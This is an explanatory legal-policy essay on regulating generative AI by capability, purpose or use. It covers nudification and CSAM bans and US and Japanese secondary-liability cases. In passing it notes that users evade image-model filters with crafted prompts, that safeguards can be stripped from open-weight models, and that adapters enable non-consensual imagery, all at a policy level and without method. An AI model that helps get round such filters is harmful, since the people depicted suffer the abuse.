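# Regulating general-purpose AI models by what they can produce

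## Capability rules, purpose rules and use rules

A capability rule is a law that forbids or restricts an AI system because of what it can produce, whether or not anyone has misused it. Much of the older law on technology instead punishes the person who does harm with a tool, or the business that sells a tool made for harm, and leaves the makers of ordinary tools alone. Two bans that depend at least partly on capability took effect in 2026, both aimed at AI-made sexual images. Minnesota's ban applied from 1 August until a federal appeals court suspended it on 2 October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The European Union's ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

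The images in question fall into two legal categories. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) shows a real, identifiable adult who did not agree to it. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts the sexual abuse of a person under eighteen, and some definitions include children who do not exist. Nudification means generating a realistic image of an identifiable person's intimate parts from an ordinary picture. Websites that offer it draw more than 40 million unique visitors a month, according to a report cited in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute and MIT.

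Legislators face a similar choice over text models that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. In both fields the technology is dual-use, meaning it has lawful and harmful uses.

### How a generator makes its output

A model is software whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer works through a huge collection of examples and adjusts the weights until the model's output resembles the examples. For an image model, these are pictures with captions.

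*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of a usual text-to-image model. A text encoder turns the user's written request, the prompt, into numbers. A denoising network uses those numbers to turn random noise into a compressed image, which an autoencoder then expands into a picture. Because the noise differs between runs, the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Text models also depend on chance. They compute a probability for each possible next fragment given the words so far, pick one and repeat.

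A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. An engineer cannot find and delete a self-contained component for forbidden pictures in the model's weights, because the model assembles pictures from concepts that it learned separately. A model trained on pictures of horses and pictures of the moon can draw a horse on the moon. For the same reason, Creţu and colleagues explain, removing abusive images from the training data is not enough to prevent a model from producing them. A model trained on images of children and on adult sexual content may combine the two even if its training data contained no examples of abuse.

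A developer who wants to prevent the combination by filtering the training data therefore has to remove something ordinary, which makes the model worse at ordinary work. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers removed pictures of people from the training data and afterwards could not get the model to draw people at all. Creţu and colleagues themselves filtered out only images of children. Their filtered models had more trouble drawing playgrounds and producing young women when the prompt was "woman" or "mother".

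Image editing also has both legitimate and abusive uses. Mai and colleagues list techniques used to make abusive images, including face swaps and inpainting (redrawing one region of a photograph), and note that none is inherently malicious. A shop's virtual fitting room and a nudification site both change the clothes in a person's photograph. Similarly, a text model's ability to find flaws in a program is useful to both engineers who want to repair them and intruders who want to exploit them.

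### Models, systems and files

People usually use a model as part of an AI system, which also includes the interface, filters and other software around the model. A safeguard is any measure that makes a system less likely to produce forbidden output. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the EU ban, lists many examples. Data cleaning happens before training. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it declines certain requests. Filters that check the prompt or the finished picture are part of the surrounding software, so whoever runs that software can switch them off.

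Much therefore depends on who runs the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The provider can watch for malicious prompts, block outputs and repair a safeguard that fails. With open weights, anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own machine and alter them. Mai and colleagues point out that once such a model is downloaded, its developer can no longer observe it directly and has only indirect signals, such as download counts and the sample images that users post.

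Alteration usually means fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new examples. A popular method leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the change in an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that the user loads on top of the model. Adapters have many innocent uses, such as giving an illustrator's pictures a consistent style. Making one takes only a few images and a consumer-grade computer, and people share them separately from the model. Mai and colleagues cite one study that found 35,000 publicly hosted variants capable of generating non-consensual images of individuals.

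### Three triggers

A use rule applies to what a person does with a system, so nobody breaks it until someone acts. For example, the US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute non-consensual intimate imagery, regardless of the technology used to produce it. Use rules can also cover making or possessing an image.

A purpose rule depends on what a system was designed or marketed to do. It applies earlier than a use rule, when somebody makes, holds or distributes the tool. Mai and colleagues give three examples, all concerning child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM. Tennessee punishes people who knowingly make, possess or distribute tools designed to produce it. In 2026, England and Wales adopted an offence that covers image generators made with the intention of creating CSAM,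 but not those merely capable of creating it.

A capability rule can apply at the same early moments, but regardless of the maker's aims. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, whoever owns or controls a website, app or program must not allow a user to nudify an image with it, unless doing so requires real technical or artistic skill from the user. A legislature could go further and forbid training a capable model. The EU declined to do this, and the preamble to its regulation states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. The duty begins when the system goes on the market or into service.

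The EU's statute combines all three kinds of rule. It distinguishes the provider, who puts an AI system on the market, from the deployer, who uses one under their own authority. A provider breaks the purpose rule if the system is intended to produce the forbidden material, and the capability rule if that material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the use rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

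### The arguments for each

Use rules are attractive because they punish the wrongdoer and spare everybody else. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, observes that no single law governs how computers are built, yet a person who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial stake in how they are regulated. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), also supports this approach. He compares a model to a web browser or a word processor, whose developers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If the law holds developers responsible anyway, Howard expects that only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make such tools.

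Use rules are not always the lighter option. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* warns that regulating by "use" or "risk" often ends in a much broader scope. This is plausible for statutes that regulate AI in hiring, lending, medicine and so on, but less so for a narrow criminal offence such as distributing an intimate image.

A more serious weakness, at least for sexual images, is timing. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Eight members had manipulated images live on a site, while others appeared on pages that linked to nudification tools or in leftover search results. The weakness does not depend on the exact count, because the EU rules in force at the time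 of the audit acted after the harm, relied on victims to find and report the images, and put their strongest duties on the largest platforms, when most of the material was on small and often offshore sites.

Capability rules are meant to apply before that point, to the party that can prevent the harm at scale. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues for this approach using the example of Grok, the xAI model whose image tool produced sexualised pictures of real people on the social network X, drawing in regulators in January 2026. Removing pictures one at a time takes more work as their number grows and doesn't prevent new ones, whereas the provider can change the system once for all its users. The essay also rejects dual use as a defence when the harm is foreseeable, severe and reducible through proportionate controls.

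That reasoning is convincing for a hosted system, where the provider's own computers make the picture. It is much less convincing for a model that the developer released a year ago and can no longer reach. The essay's remark that there is "no innovation defense" for producing CSAM more efficiently is true but of limited relevance, because a capability rule usually restricts a general skill at drawing or editing people. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, argues more modestly that rules on how developers build and release the most advanced models could make up for gaps in regulation at the point of use. On that view the two kinds of rule complement each other, and the EU has drafted its ban in the same way.

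Purpose rules fall between capability rules and use rules. They allow the state to act before there is a victim, without restricting general-purpose models, but the state must prove intention. Texas's "sole intent" requirement looks especially easy to escape, since a developer need only show some other genuine aim. Technical evidence may not help the prosecutor much, because according to Mai and colleagues, how to determine whether a model is specialised for abuse is still an open research question.

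### Four test cases

The three triggers give the same answer for some products and different answers for others. Four cases cover most of the range.

Case A is a one-click undressing app, which only turns uploaded photographs of clothed people into nude images of them. Its advertising proves its purpose and its output proves its capability. Each customer who makes an image of someone without consent may also break a use rule. The main difficulty is finding the app's operator.

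Case B is a hosted general image editor with filters. Millions of people might use it for holiday photographs and product pictures, and a few will try to get nudes of a classmate. Grok Imagine is a real example. As MPR News reported, xAI told the appeals court that the tool has "rigorous protections" against such images, and the company has begun suing users it accuses of evading them. A purpose rule does not cover case B. Under a capability rule, whether the editor is legal depends on how often the rule allows its filters to fail.

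Case C is an open-weight image model whose filters anyone can remove. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the forum 4chan, found that Stable Diffusion and Wan, the two main open model families used there, lacked effective protection. It recommends stronger safeguards before release because they make abuse harder, even if they cannot fully prevent it. The drafter has to decide whether making abuse harder should be enough to satisfy the law.

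Case D is an adapter trained on one real person's photographs. The file produces nothing on its own, but when loaded on a suitable model it produces images of that person in any scene the model can draw. The photographs can be ordinary ones from a public profile, and the maker may be a hobbyist rather than a company. An actor who licenses their own likeness might commission an identical file, so neither the file's contents nor its function shows whether the maker had permission.

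### What a drafter has to settle

Five questions follow, and the order matters because each answer narrows the next.

1. Which output does the rule forbid? CSAM is never consensual, so a picture can be unlawful on its face. An intimate image of an adult depends on two facts that the picture may not reveal: whether the person is real and identifiable, and whether they agreed. Mai and colleagues find that existing guidance does not specify how close a likeness has to be.

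2. Which object does it cover: a model, a system or a file? The EU's AI Act, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, treats AI systems and general-purpose AI models as separate things, and the new ban concerns systems. Some lawyers might try to reach the model file through existing image offences, since British and American guidance already counts data that converts into a picture as a picture. Mai and colleagues doubt that this works simply. A zip file holds one particular set of images, whereas weights hold a learned function.

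3. Which standard makes a system "capable"? Output depends on chance, so a bare "can produce" is very wide. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the probability of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the formula on which Creţu and colleagues build their measure of difficulty. A model that yields a forbidden image once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of yielding one to somebody who tries a thousand times.

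4. What proof is enough? The obvious test is to attempt the forbidden output, and for CSAM the attempt may itself be a crime. England and Wales have legislated for authorised testing but had not yet put the scheme into operation when Mai and colleagues wrote, in November 2026. The United States has no equivalent.

5. Who answers for a breach? The candidates include the model's developer, the person who fine-tuned it, the platform that hosts the file, the provider of the finished app and the user. Making anyone but the direct wrongdoer pay is secondary liability, legal responsibility for a wrong that somebody else commits. One established ground for it is inducement, which means actively encouraging others to commit the wrong with one's product; American courts drew the limits in copyright disputes, among them the Betamax case about video recorders. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes a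 different approach for the most advanced AI, a statute that applies to large developers as companies, in the way that financial regulation applies to banks. That could suit weapons and cyberattack risks, where the most capable models come from a small number of firms. It would miss the hobbyist in case D entirely.

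## What courts decided about video recorders, file-sharing software and internet providers

American law on dual-use products comes mostly from patent and copyright cases. Typically, the owner of a patent or copyright could not stop thousands of customers from infringing it, so the owner sued the company that supplied their equipment. Judges in these cases worked out in some detail what it means for a product to be "capable of" something, and they excuse a seller whose product is capable of substantial lawful use. A capability rule instead restricts a provider whose system is capable of unlawful output, even if the system also has substantial lawful uses, as a general-purpose image model does.

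### The staple-article rule in patent law

Someone who builds a patented machine without permission infringes the patent directly, while a firm that sells one of its parts does not. From the 1870s, however, American judges held such sellers liable when the part had no other use, and Congress put this rule into the Patent Act in 1952. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reproduces the text, under which a seller is liable only if it supplies a material part of the invention knowing that the part is specially adapted for infringement. The provision exempts the sale of a "staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing ...". A separate provision makes anyone who actively induces infringement liable, even if the goods are staples.

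There are two reasons for the rule. First, a court can fairly presume that someone who sells a part with no lawful use meant the buyer to infringe, but it can't infer that from the sale of a part with many lawful uses. Second, a patent owner who could sue the sellers of ordinary bolts would in effect control the market in bolts, which the patent never covered.

In an early copyright case, the Supreme Court in 1911 held the Kalem Company liable for an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben-Hur*, although Kalem only sold the reels and other people showed them in theatres. Justice Holmes contrasted Kalem, which had advertised its film for the infringing use, with a liquor dealer, who does not become an accomplice merely by supposing that a customer will use the drink illegally.

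### Sony v. Universal (1984)

The U.S. Supreme Court brought the staple-article rule into copyright law in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Sony made the Betamax, a home video recorder. Universal and Disney sued in 1976 for damages and an injunction against making and selling the machine, but sought nothing from the people who taped their programmes. Sony won 5–4. According to Ochoa, the justices had at first voted 5–4 against Sony, and Justice O'Connor changed sides. Video recorders had meanwhile become common household objects. Americans owned about 800,000 at the time of the trial, and manufacturers had sold about 10 million by the time the case reached the Supreme Court.

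Both sides had surveyed several hundred Betamax owners in 1978. In both surveys, most owners mainly used the machine for time-shifting, which meant recording a programme to watch once later and then erasing it. A substantial number also kept libraries of tapes. In Sony's survey, over 80% of owners watched at least as much regular television as before. Sports made up 7.3% of all recording in that survey, and the sports leagues testified that they did not object. Fred Rogers, the presenter of a well-known children's programme, testified that he did not object either.

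The majority found two kinds of lawful use in this evidence. Some copyright owners permitted home taping, and time-shifting without permission was usually fair use, an exception in copyright law for copying that does not unduly harm the owner. Sony was therefore not liable. Justice Stevens wrote that its product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses", even if lawful use was not widespread.

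Potential use counted because a new product's early uses are a poor guide to its later ones. The studios argued that infringing uses outweighed lawful ones, but the trial judge had answered that a ban would be extremely harsh "whatever the future percentage" turned out to be. The Supreme Court relied both on the copying that owners already permitted and on a significant potential for authorised copying in the future. Two decades later, Justice Breyer pointed out that the *Sony* opinion had not mentioned the home-video rental business, which grew up around the recorder. Had the Court set a minimum share of lawful use, it would have judged the recorder by how its first buyers used it.

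The rule is inexact. Ochoa notes that Stevens worded it three different ways in three consecutive sentences, none of which matches the patent statute. The Court also declined to decide how much lawful use is enough, because time-shifting satisfied the test on any reading.

Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, would have based liability on how people actually used the recorder. He accepted that a manufacturer should escape liability if a significant portion of the use is lawful, since otherwise the makers of typewriters and cameras would be at risk. But if virtually all of the use is infringing, he argued, the manufacturer is knowingly profiting from infringement. He wanted the trial court to determine the proportion of infringing use. He also suggested that Sony might be able to build a recorder that let broadcasters jam the taping of individual programmes, an early version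 of the argument about safeguards. The majority imposed no duty to build in such safeguards.

### Napster (2001) and Aimster (2003)

Sony's only contact with its customers was when they bought a video recorder, while Napster's software connected to the company's computers each time someone used it. Users copied music files directly from each other's machines but found them through a central index that Napster ran. The plaintiffs presented evidence that 87% of the available files were copyrighted.

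A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, unanimously ruled against Napster in 2001. The judges accepted that under *Sony* they could not hold the company liable for the design of its system alone, so they relied on what it could do once the system was in use. Ochoa quotes the resulting test: Napster could be liable for contributing to infringement only to the extent that it had reasonable knowledge of specific infringing files, knew or should have known that they were available on its system, and failed to stop them spreading. The company also faced vicarious liability, which applies, even without knowledge, to someone who profits directly from a wrong and has the right and ability to supervise the wrongdoer. Napster could search its index and bar users, so it had to use those powers.

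How effectively Napster had to block infringing material became a separate dispute. Lawrence Lessig recounts in *Free Culture* (2004) that Napster offered the trial court a filter that blocked 99.4% of the identified infringing material, and that the court found this insufficient. Napster could not comply with the injunction and shut down. In this case, a standard of reasonable knowledge quickly became one of near perfection, which is a risk to consider when drafting a duty to filter.

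Aimster, a similar service, let people exchange files through instant messaging and encrypted the exchanges. Its operator said the encryption kept him from knowing what users copied. In 2003 Judge Richard Posner, writing for a unanimous Seventh Circuit panel, treated this as wilful blindness, which the law equates with knowledge.

Posner also proposed a different test for services with mixed uses. A court should estimate how much of the use is lawful and how much is infringing. If the infringing use is substantial, the provider must show that eliminating it, or at least reducing it substantially, would have been disproportionately costly. A provider with many lawful users could therefore still be liable for leaving out a cheap and effective filter, while one whose only available filter was expensive and unreliable might not be liable. Posner did not need to make this estimate, because Aimster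 had produced no evidence that anyone used its service lawfully. *Aimster* comes closest of these decisions to the EU's duty to have adequate safeguards, but the Supreme Court never adopted its cost test.

### Grokster (2005)

The next generation of file-sharing companies built software without Napster's central index. Grokster's software kept temporary indexes on some users' computers, and StreamCast's program, Morpheus, passed a search from one user to the next. Neither company could see which files people were copying. The Ninth Circuit found the companies not liable because the software was capable of substantial lawful use and they did not know of specific infringements when they could have acted.

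In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed with that result. A statistician working for the film studios had estimated that nearly 90% of the files available through Grokster's network were copyrighted, and people had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the two programs. But the Court based its decision on intent rather than on these numbers. Justice Souter wrote for the Court that someone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, and shows that aim by clear expression or other active steps, is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the product also has lawful uses.

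Souter stressed three kinds of evidence of that aim. Both companies pursued Napster's former users, a known market for infringement, and one of StreamCast's draft advertisements asked where those users had gone "when the lights went off at Napster". Neither company tried to develop a filter for infringing files. Both made their money from advertising, so their income rose with use, which was mostly infringing.

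The last two items could not have established liability by themselves. In a footnote that later defendants have often quoted, Souter wrote that a court could not find contributory liability merely because a company failed to take steps against infringement, if its product had substantial lawful uses. Under a capability rule, that failure alone can be an offence. A capability rule can also apply before any misuse, whereas liability for inducement requires proof that someone actually infringed.

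The justices left open what "capable" means, and the six who discussed it split evenly. Breyer, joined by Stevens and O'Connor, thought that Grokster passed the *Sony* test. About 10% of the files appeared to be lawful, and in *Sony* only about 9% of recordings had been of programmes whose owners consented. He wrote that a figure like 10% might not be enough if it were fixed, but that lawful sharing of public-domain films, free software and research data was likely to grow. He read "capable" to mean "a plausible, not simply a theoretical, likelihood" that such uses will come about.

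Ginsburg, joined by Rehnquist and Kennedy, wanted better evidence of lawful use. Grokster's witnesses had offered mostly anecdotes, some of them second-hand. One said in a written declaration that he welcomed the sharing of his films through the software, then testified that he had no understanding of Grokster and did not know whether anyone used it to share them. Ginsburg added that a large number of lawful files can still be a tiny part of the total, and that the lower courts had confused the uses of these two products with the uses of peer-to-peer technology in general.

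Ginsburg was right about the evidence, and her distinction between a product and a technology matters for AI because a developer can easily defend a particular app by listing the benefits of image models in general. Breyer answered that inventors would bear the uncertainty. If they had to prove future lawful uses with business plans and profit estimates, they could not know before release whether a court would believe them. He also doubted that judges could settle technical disputes. The studios said filtering was easy, while Grokster and several apparently disinterested computer scientists said it was not.

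### Cox v. Sony (2026)

For two decades after *Grokster*, lower courts kept applying a broader rule from a 1971 decision, under which a person who knows of an infringement and materially contributes to it is liable. The Supreme Court appears to have ended this practice on 25 March 2026.

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other record companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal file-sharing to particular internet addresses. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years. Cox's policy was to warn subscribers, then suspend them, then consider ending their service after 13 notices. In that period, it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified in the notices.

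A jury found Cox liable on every ground and awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, a total of $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit rejected vicarious liability, because Cox charged a flat fee and earned nothing extra from infringement, and ordered a new decision on damages. But it upheld the finding of contributory infringement, reasoning that a supplier is culpable if it keeps serving a customer it knows is an infringer.

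The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that finding as well. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or that the service is "tailored to" infringement, meaning it is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Neither was true of Cox. It had discouraged infringement, though half-heartedly, and people use internet access for countless lawful purposes. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it did not prove that Cox intended it.

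Thomas's main reason was that the Copyright Act does not mention liability for other people's infringement. When Congress wants such liability, it usually says so, as it did in the Patent Act. The Court was unwilling to extend this liability beyond its precedents.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the word "only". She argued that *Sony* and *Grokster* had expressly left room for other common-law grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting, and that the majority closed them off "without any meaningful explanation". She also pointed to a 1998 statute that protects internet companies from copyright claims if, among other things, they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Companies that face no realistic liability have little reason to qualify for that protection. Thomas answered that the statute creates defences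 and does not impose duties.

Sotomayor would have asked whether Cox intended to help particular people infringe. In her view, Cox could not have intended this, because a notice identified only an internet connection. One connection might serve a family, a neighbour with the password, a university residence or a whole regional internet company.

Ochoa thinks the Court should have followed her. He observes that Thomas cites a Ginsburg opinion for "tailored", but the word does not appear in it, and that Ginsburg did not describe the two grounds as the only ones. His more important objection is that the majority treats a service like a product. Sony could not know which customers would infringe and never dealt with them again, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with its users and may learn that a specific one is infringing.

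If courts applied the *Cox* test to abusive images, the one-click undressing app (case A) would be the only one of the four test cases that was clearly unlawful. It has no substantial lawful use, and its operator advertises the unlawful one. The makers of the filtered image editor (case B) and the open-weight model (case C) would not be liable without evidence of inducement, even if they knew about misuse or their filters were weak. For an adapter trained on one person's photographs (case D), the result might depend on whether the court considered that file alone or adapters in general.

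### Japan's Winny case

Japan prosecuted a developer of file-sharing software. Isamu Kaneko, a research assistant at the University of Tokyo, released a program called Winny in 2002 that let people exchange files anonymously without a central server. Police arrested him in 2004 on suspicion of aiding copyright infringement by two users. The Kyoto District Court convicted him in 2006 and fined him 1.5 million yen. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in December 2011 by four votes to one.

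The majority held that a developer who releases software to the public with both lawful and unlawful uses is an accomplice in two situations. The first is when the developer knows that a specific infringement is about to happen and accepts it. The second is when more than an exceptional few of the recipients are highly likely to infringe, and the developer knows and accepts this. Given an estimate that about 40% of the files on the network were unauthorised copies, the judges found the probability of infringement high enough. They acquitted Kaneko, who had warned users not to exchange illegal files, because the evidence did not show that he had recognised and accepted this probability.

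An American court applying *Cox* would not have considered Kaneko's state of mind about his users, because knowledge of infringement no longer counts. The Japanese test is closer to Blackmun's dissent in *Sony* because it considers how people actually use the software. That makes it more sensitive to harm, but a developer cannot know at release what share of users will misuse a program. Kaneko won his case after more than seven years.

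### Did these rulings affect innovation?

Judges on both sides assumed that liability discourages investment. Two later studies tried to find out whether it does.

In 2008, the Second Circuit in New York ruled on a plan by Cablevision, a cable company, to offer video recorders that it would keep in its own buildings and customers would operate from home. The court held that the customer who orders a recording makes the copy, not Cablevision. This reduced the legal risk for anyone who stores other people's files. In *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011), the economist Josh Lerner compared investment in American cloud-computing firms before and after the ruling with investment in European ones, which the ruling did not affect. He estimated that the ruling led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of additional American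 investment over two and a half years.

The comparison with Europe helps separate the ruling's effect from worldwide trends such as the financial crisis, which worsened a few weeks later. It does not rule out the effects of other differences between the two markets, and American cloud companies were growing fast anyway. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade association, paid for the study. The ruling concerned who makes a copy, so it is only indirect evidence of what a rule about capability would do.

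Michael Carrier, a law professor, interviewed 31 founders, chief executives and other senior people from technology companies, record labels and venture capital firms for *Copyright and Innovation* (2012). Many of them said that the *Napster* ruling and the lawsuits that followed, some against investors themselves, drove investors away from digital music. The interviews help explain why better than investment totals can, because they describe what people feared. But the interviewees were recalling events from a decade earlier and had a stake in the subject. The collapse of internet shares in 2000 and 2001 also frightened investors, and Carrier had no comparison group.

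Together, the two studies make it likely that broad or unpredictable liability reduces investment in the businesses exposed to it. Neither measured the harm that the liability prevented, so they cannot show whether preventing it was worth the lost investment.

There is also some evidence on suing users instead. In his *Grokster* opinion, Breyer cited surveys suggesting that the number of Americans downloading files fell from a peak of about 35 million to about 23 million within a year of the record companies' first lawsuits against individuals. He acknowledged reports that the effect was fading. Record companies could at least identify people by their internet addresses, and listeners could turn to cheap, lawful paid downloads, whereas there is no lawful substitute for a nude picture of a classmate who has not agreed to it.

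### Cox in the lawsuits against AI companies

Copyright owners have sued AI companies both for training models on their works and for what the models produce. Before *Cox*, claims that a company contributed to its users' infringement could get past the first stage of a lawsuit fairly easily. In December 2025, Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, let the publisher Ziff Davis proceed with such a claim against OpenAI. The standard he applied included "constructive" knowledge, meaning what the company should have known. *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025), from the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, warned that the Supreme Court might soon reject that standard.

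AI companies began citing *Cox* within weeks of the decision, according to *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal* (Robertson, 2026). In April the Singapore firm Nanonoble cited it against Disney, which had sued over the MiniMax video generator. OpenAI cited it on 11 June in a filing against four news companies, according to *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims* (Clough, 2026). *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported two weeks later that the newspaper had dropped its claim. Ziff Davis dropped its claim too. The Times and the Daily News then asked to add new theories of contributory infringement, this time against Microsoft. Judge Stein refused because they had not shown good cause for the change, according to *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement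 claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

In July the image company Midjourney asked a Los Angeles court to reject the film studios' contributory claim on the same ground. It argued that nothing showed it had encouraged users to produce copyrighted material, according to Mealey's' *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

Not every defendant has succeeded. *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes a May ruling against NVIDIA, which supplies a toolkit for building language models. NVIDIA argued that the toolkit was a general-purpose platform, like internet access. The writers suing it targeted only a set of scripts inside the toolkit, which allegedly did nothing except download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. The judge found it plausible that the scripts had no lawful use and let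 the claim continue. He was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would be enough to support the claim.

The outcome can therefore depend on whether a court examines a whole platform or a single function of it, since almost any platform has substantial lawful uses but one of its functions may have none. An "undress" button in a general photo editor could fail the *Cox* test even if the editor passes. Similarly, an adapter could fail even if the library that hosts it contains a million harmless ones.

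Another early ruling, against Twitter, suggests that some judges will resist *Cox*. A photographer had sent more than 100 notices about specific pictures and alleged that the company ignored them all. The judge let the claims proceed, distinguishing the case from *Cox* because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Ochoa calls a similar distinction tenuous, because on a literal reading of *Cox* even knowledge of specific infringing files is not enough for liability without active encouragement.

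Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), a law firm's note for AI companies and copyright owners, concludes that evidence of product design, marketing and internal messages will now matter most. A rule that bases liability on purpose depends on such evidence. American copyright law has thus moved further from basing liability on what a product can do, while some legislatures have moved towards doing so.

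### Is a generator like a recorder?

The comparison fails in one respect, because a recorder copies what its user supplies, while a model composes the output. The majority in *Sony* relied on a similar distinction. When the studios cited the *Ben-Hur* case, Justice Stevens replied that Kalem had supplied the work itself, whereas Sony supplied only a machine and the studios broadcast the programmes. A nudification system falls between the two, because the user supplies a photograph of a clothed person and the system adds a naked body that was not in the photograph.

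If the provider itself makes the forbidden thing, it may be directly liable, and the cases on secondary liability become irrelevant. Ochoa notes that direct liability in copyright law requires neither knowledge nor intention. The studios suing Midjourney and MiniMax took this approach by concentrating on the pictures and videos the systems produce, which Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) called a new twist. Ziff Davis likewise pleaded infringement by ChatGPT's outputs separately from contributory infringement, and Judge Stein's *Opinion and Order* (2025) records that OpenAI did not move to dismiss the output claim. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), a court allowed publishers to proceed with a direct claim against the developer Cohere over summaries its models had written.

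AI companies can answer with the *Cablevision* ruling. The recording machine stood in the company's building, yet the court held that the customer made the copy by ordering it. A user who requests a picture also gives an order, which the system carries out without any employee taking part. This is a serious argument, but the cable customer chose a particular programme and received exactly that, while a person who writes a ten-word prompt leaves nearly everything about the picture to the system. The argument is stronger when the user does more, for instance by spending an evening on prompts that evade a filter. It is strongest for open weights, where the comparison with the Betamax is quite close because the developer runs nothing when the user makes the picture.

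Providers of hosted AI generators also have more control than internet providers. *Cox* extended the protection for video recorders to services, so an AI company can fairly say that a continuing relationship with users no longer matters. But the opinion also stressed that internet providers cannot directly control how people use their connections or tell one user from another. A hosted generator receives each request and produces each result, and its provider can refuse either. That difference does not help a plaintiff under the majority's rule, but if Sotomayor's view had prevailed, a provider that kept serving an account after repeated attempts at nudification would have been much more exposed to liability than Cox was.

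The comparison also calls for caution because these judges were weighing money against innovation. Breyer sided with technology partly because it was unclear whether file-sharing reduced the amount or quality of creative work, and partly because record companies had other remedies. Neither point applies to a person whose face is in an abusive image. The comparison does hold for the harm a ban would do to lawful users. Someone who retouches wedding photographs would lose as much from an overbroad ban on image editors as a television viewer would have lost from a ban on recorders.

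### What the cases leave to legislatures

Legislatures can still go further than these decisions did. In *Sony* and *Cox* the Supreme Court was interpreting the Copyright Act, which does not mention secondary liability, and it cited that omission as a reason for restraint. Stevens noted that Congress had not enacted "a flat prohibition against the sale of machines" that make home taping possible, and said it might well look at the technology again. Congress has since passed laws that restrict certain copying tools because of their design.

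The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) sets out how Congress could respond to *Cox*. Congress could define what counts as materially contributing to infringement, specify the knowledge or intent required, or list the evidence that proves intent. It could also require providers to meet the conditions in the 1998 statute, which are now an optional way to gain protection from liability. The report mentions that the ruling will affect cases involving users of generative AI, among others.

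A company that challenges a capability rule therefore cannot win just by citing *Sony*. It can still argue that the reasons behind *Sony* are good policy, since a legislature that ignores them may deprive the public of a useful product to stop a minority of users from misusing it. Breyer's practical worries also apply to statutes. Developers still have to know before release whether their product is lawful, and somebody still has to decide whether a better filter was feasible. A legislature can answer some of this in advance by specifying which safeguards are enough, whereas the courts in the file-sharing cases could only decide afterwards, one defendant at a time.

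## Bans on AI systems that make abusive sexual images

The 2026 bans in the European Union and Minnesota both regulate AI systems by what they can produce. They differ most in how they treat safeguards. Under the EU ban, the provider of a general-purpose system is not liable if its safeguards against forbidden images are good enough. Minnesota's ban has no such defence and exempts only tools that require real skill to use. Britain, Texas, Tennessee and California have passed narrower laws, which depend on a tool's purpose or on who keeps a nudification service running.

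### How the EU ban came about

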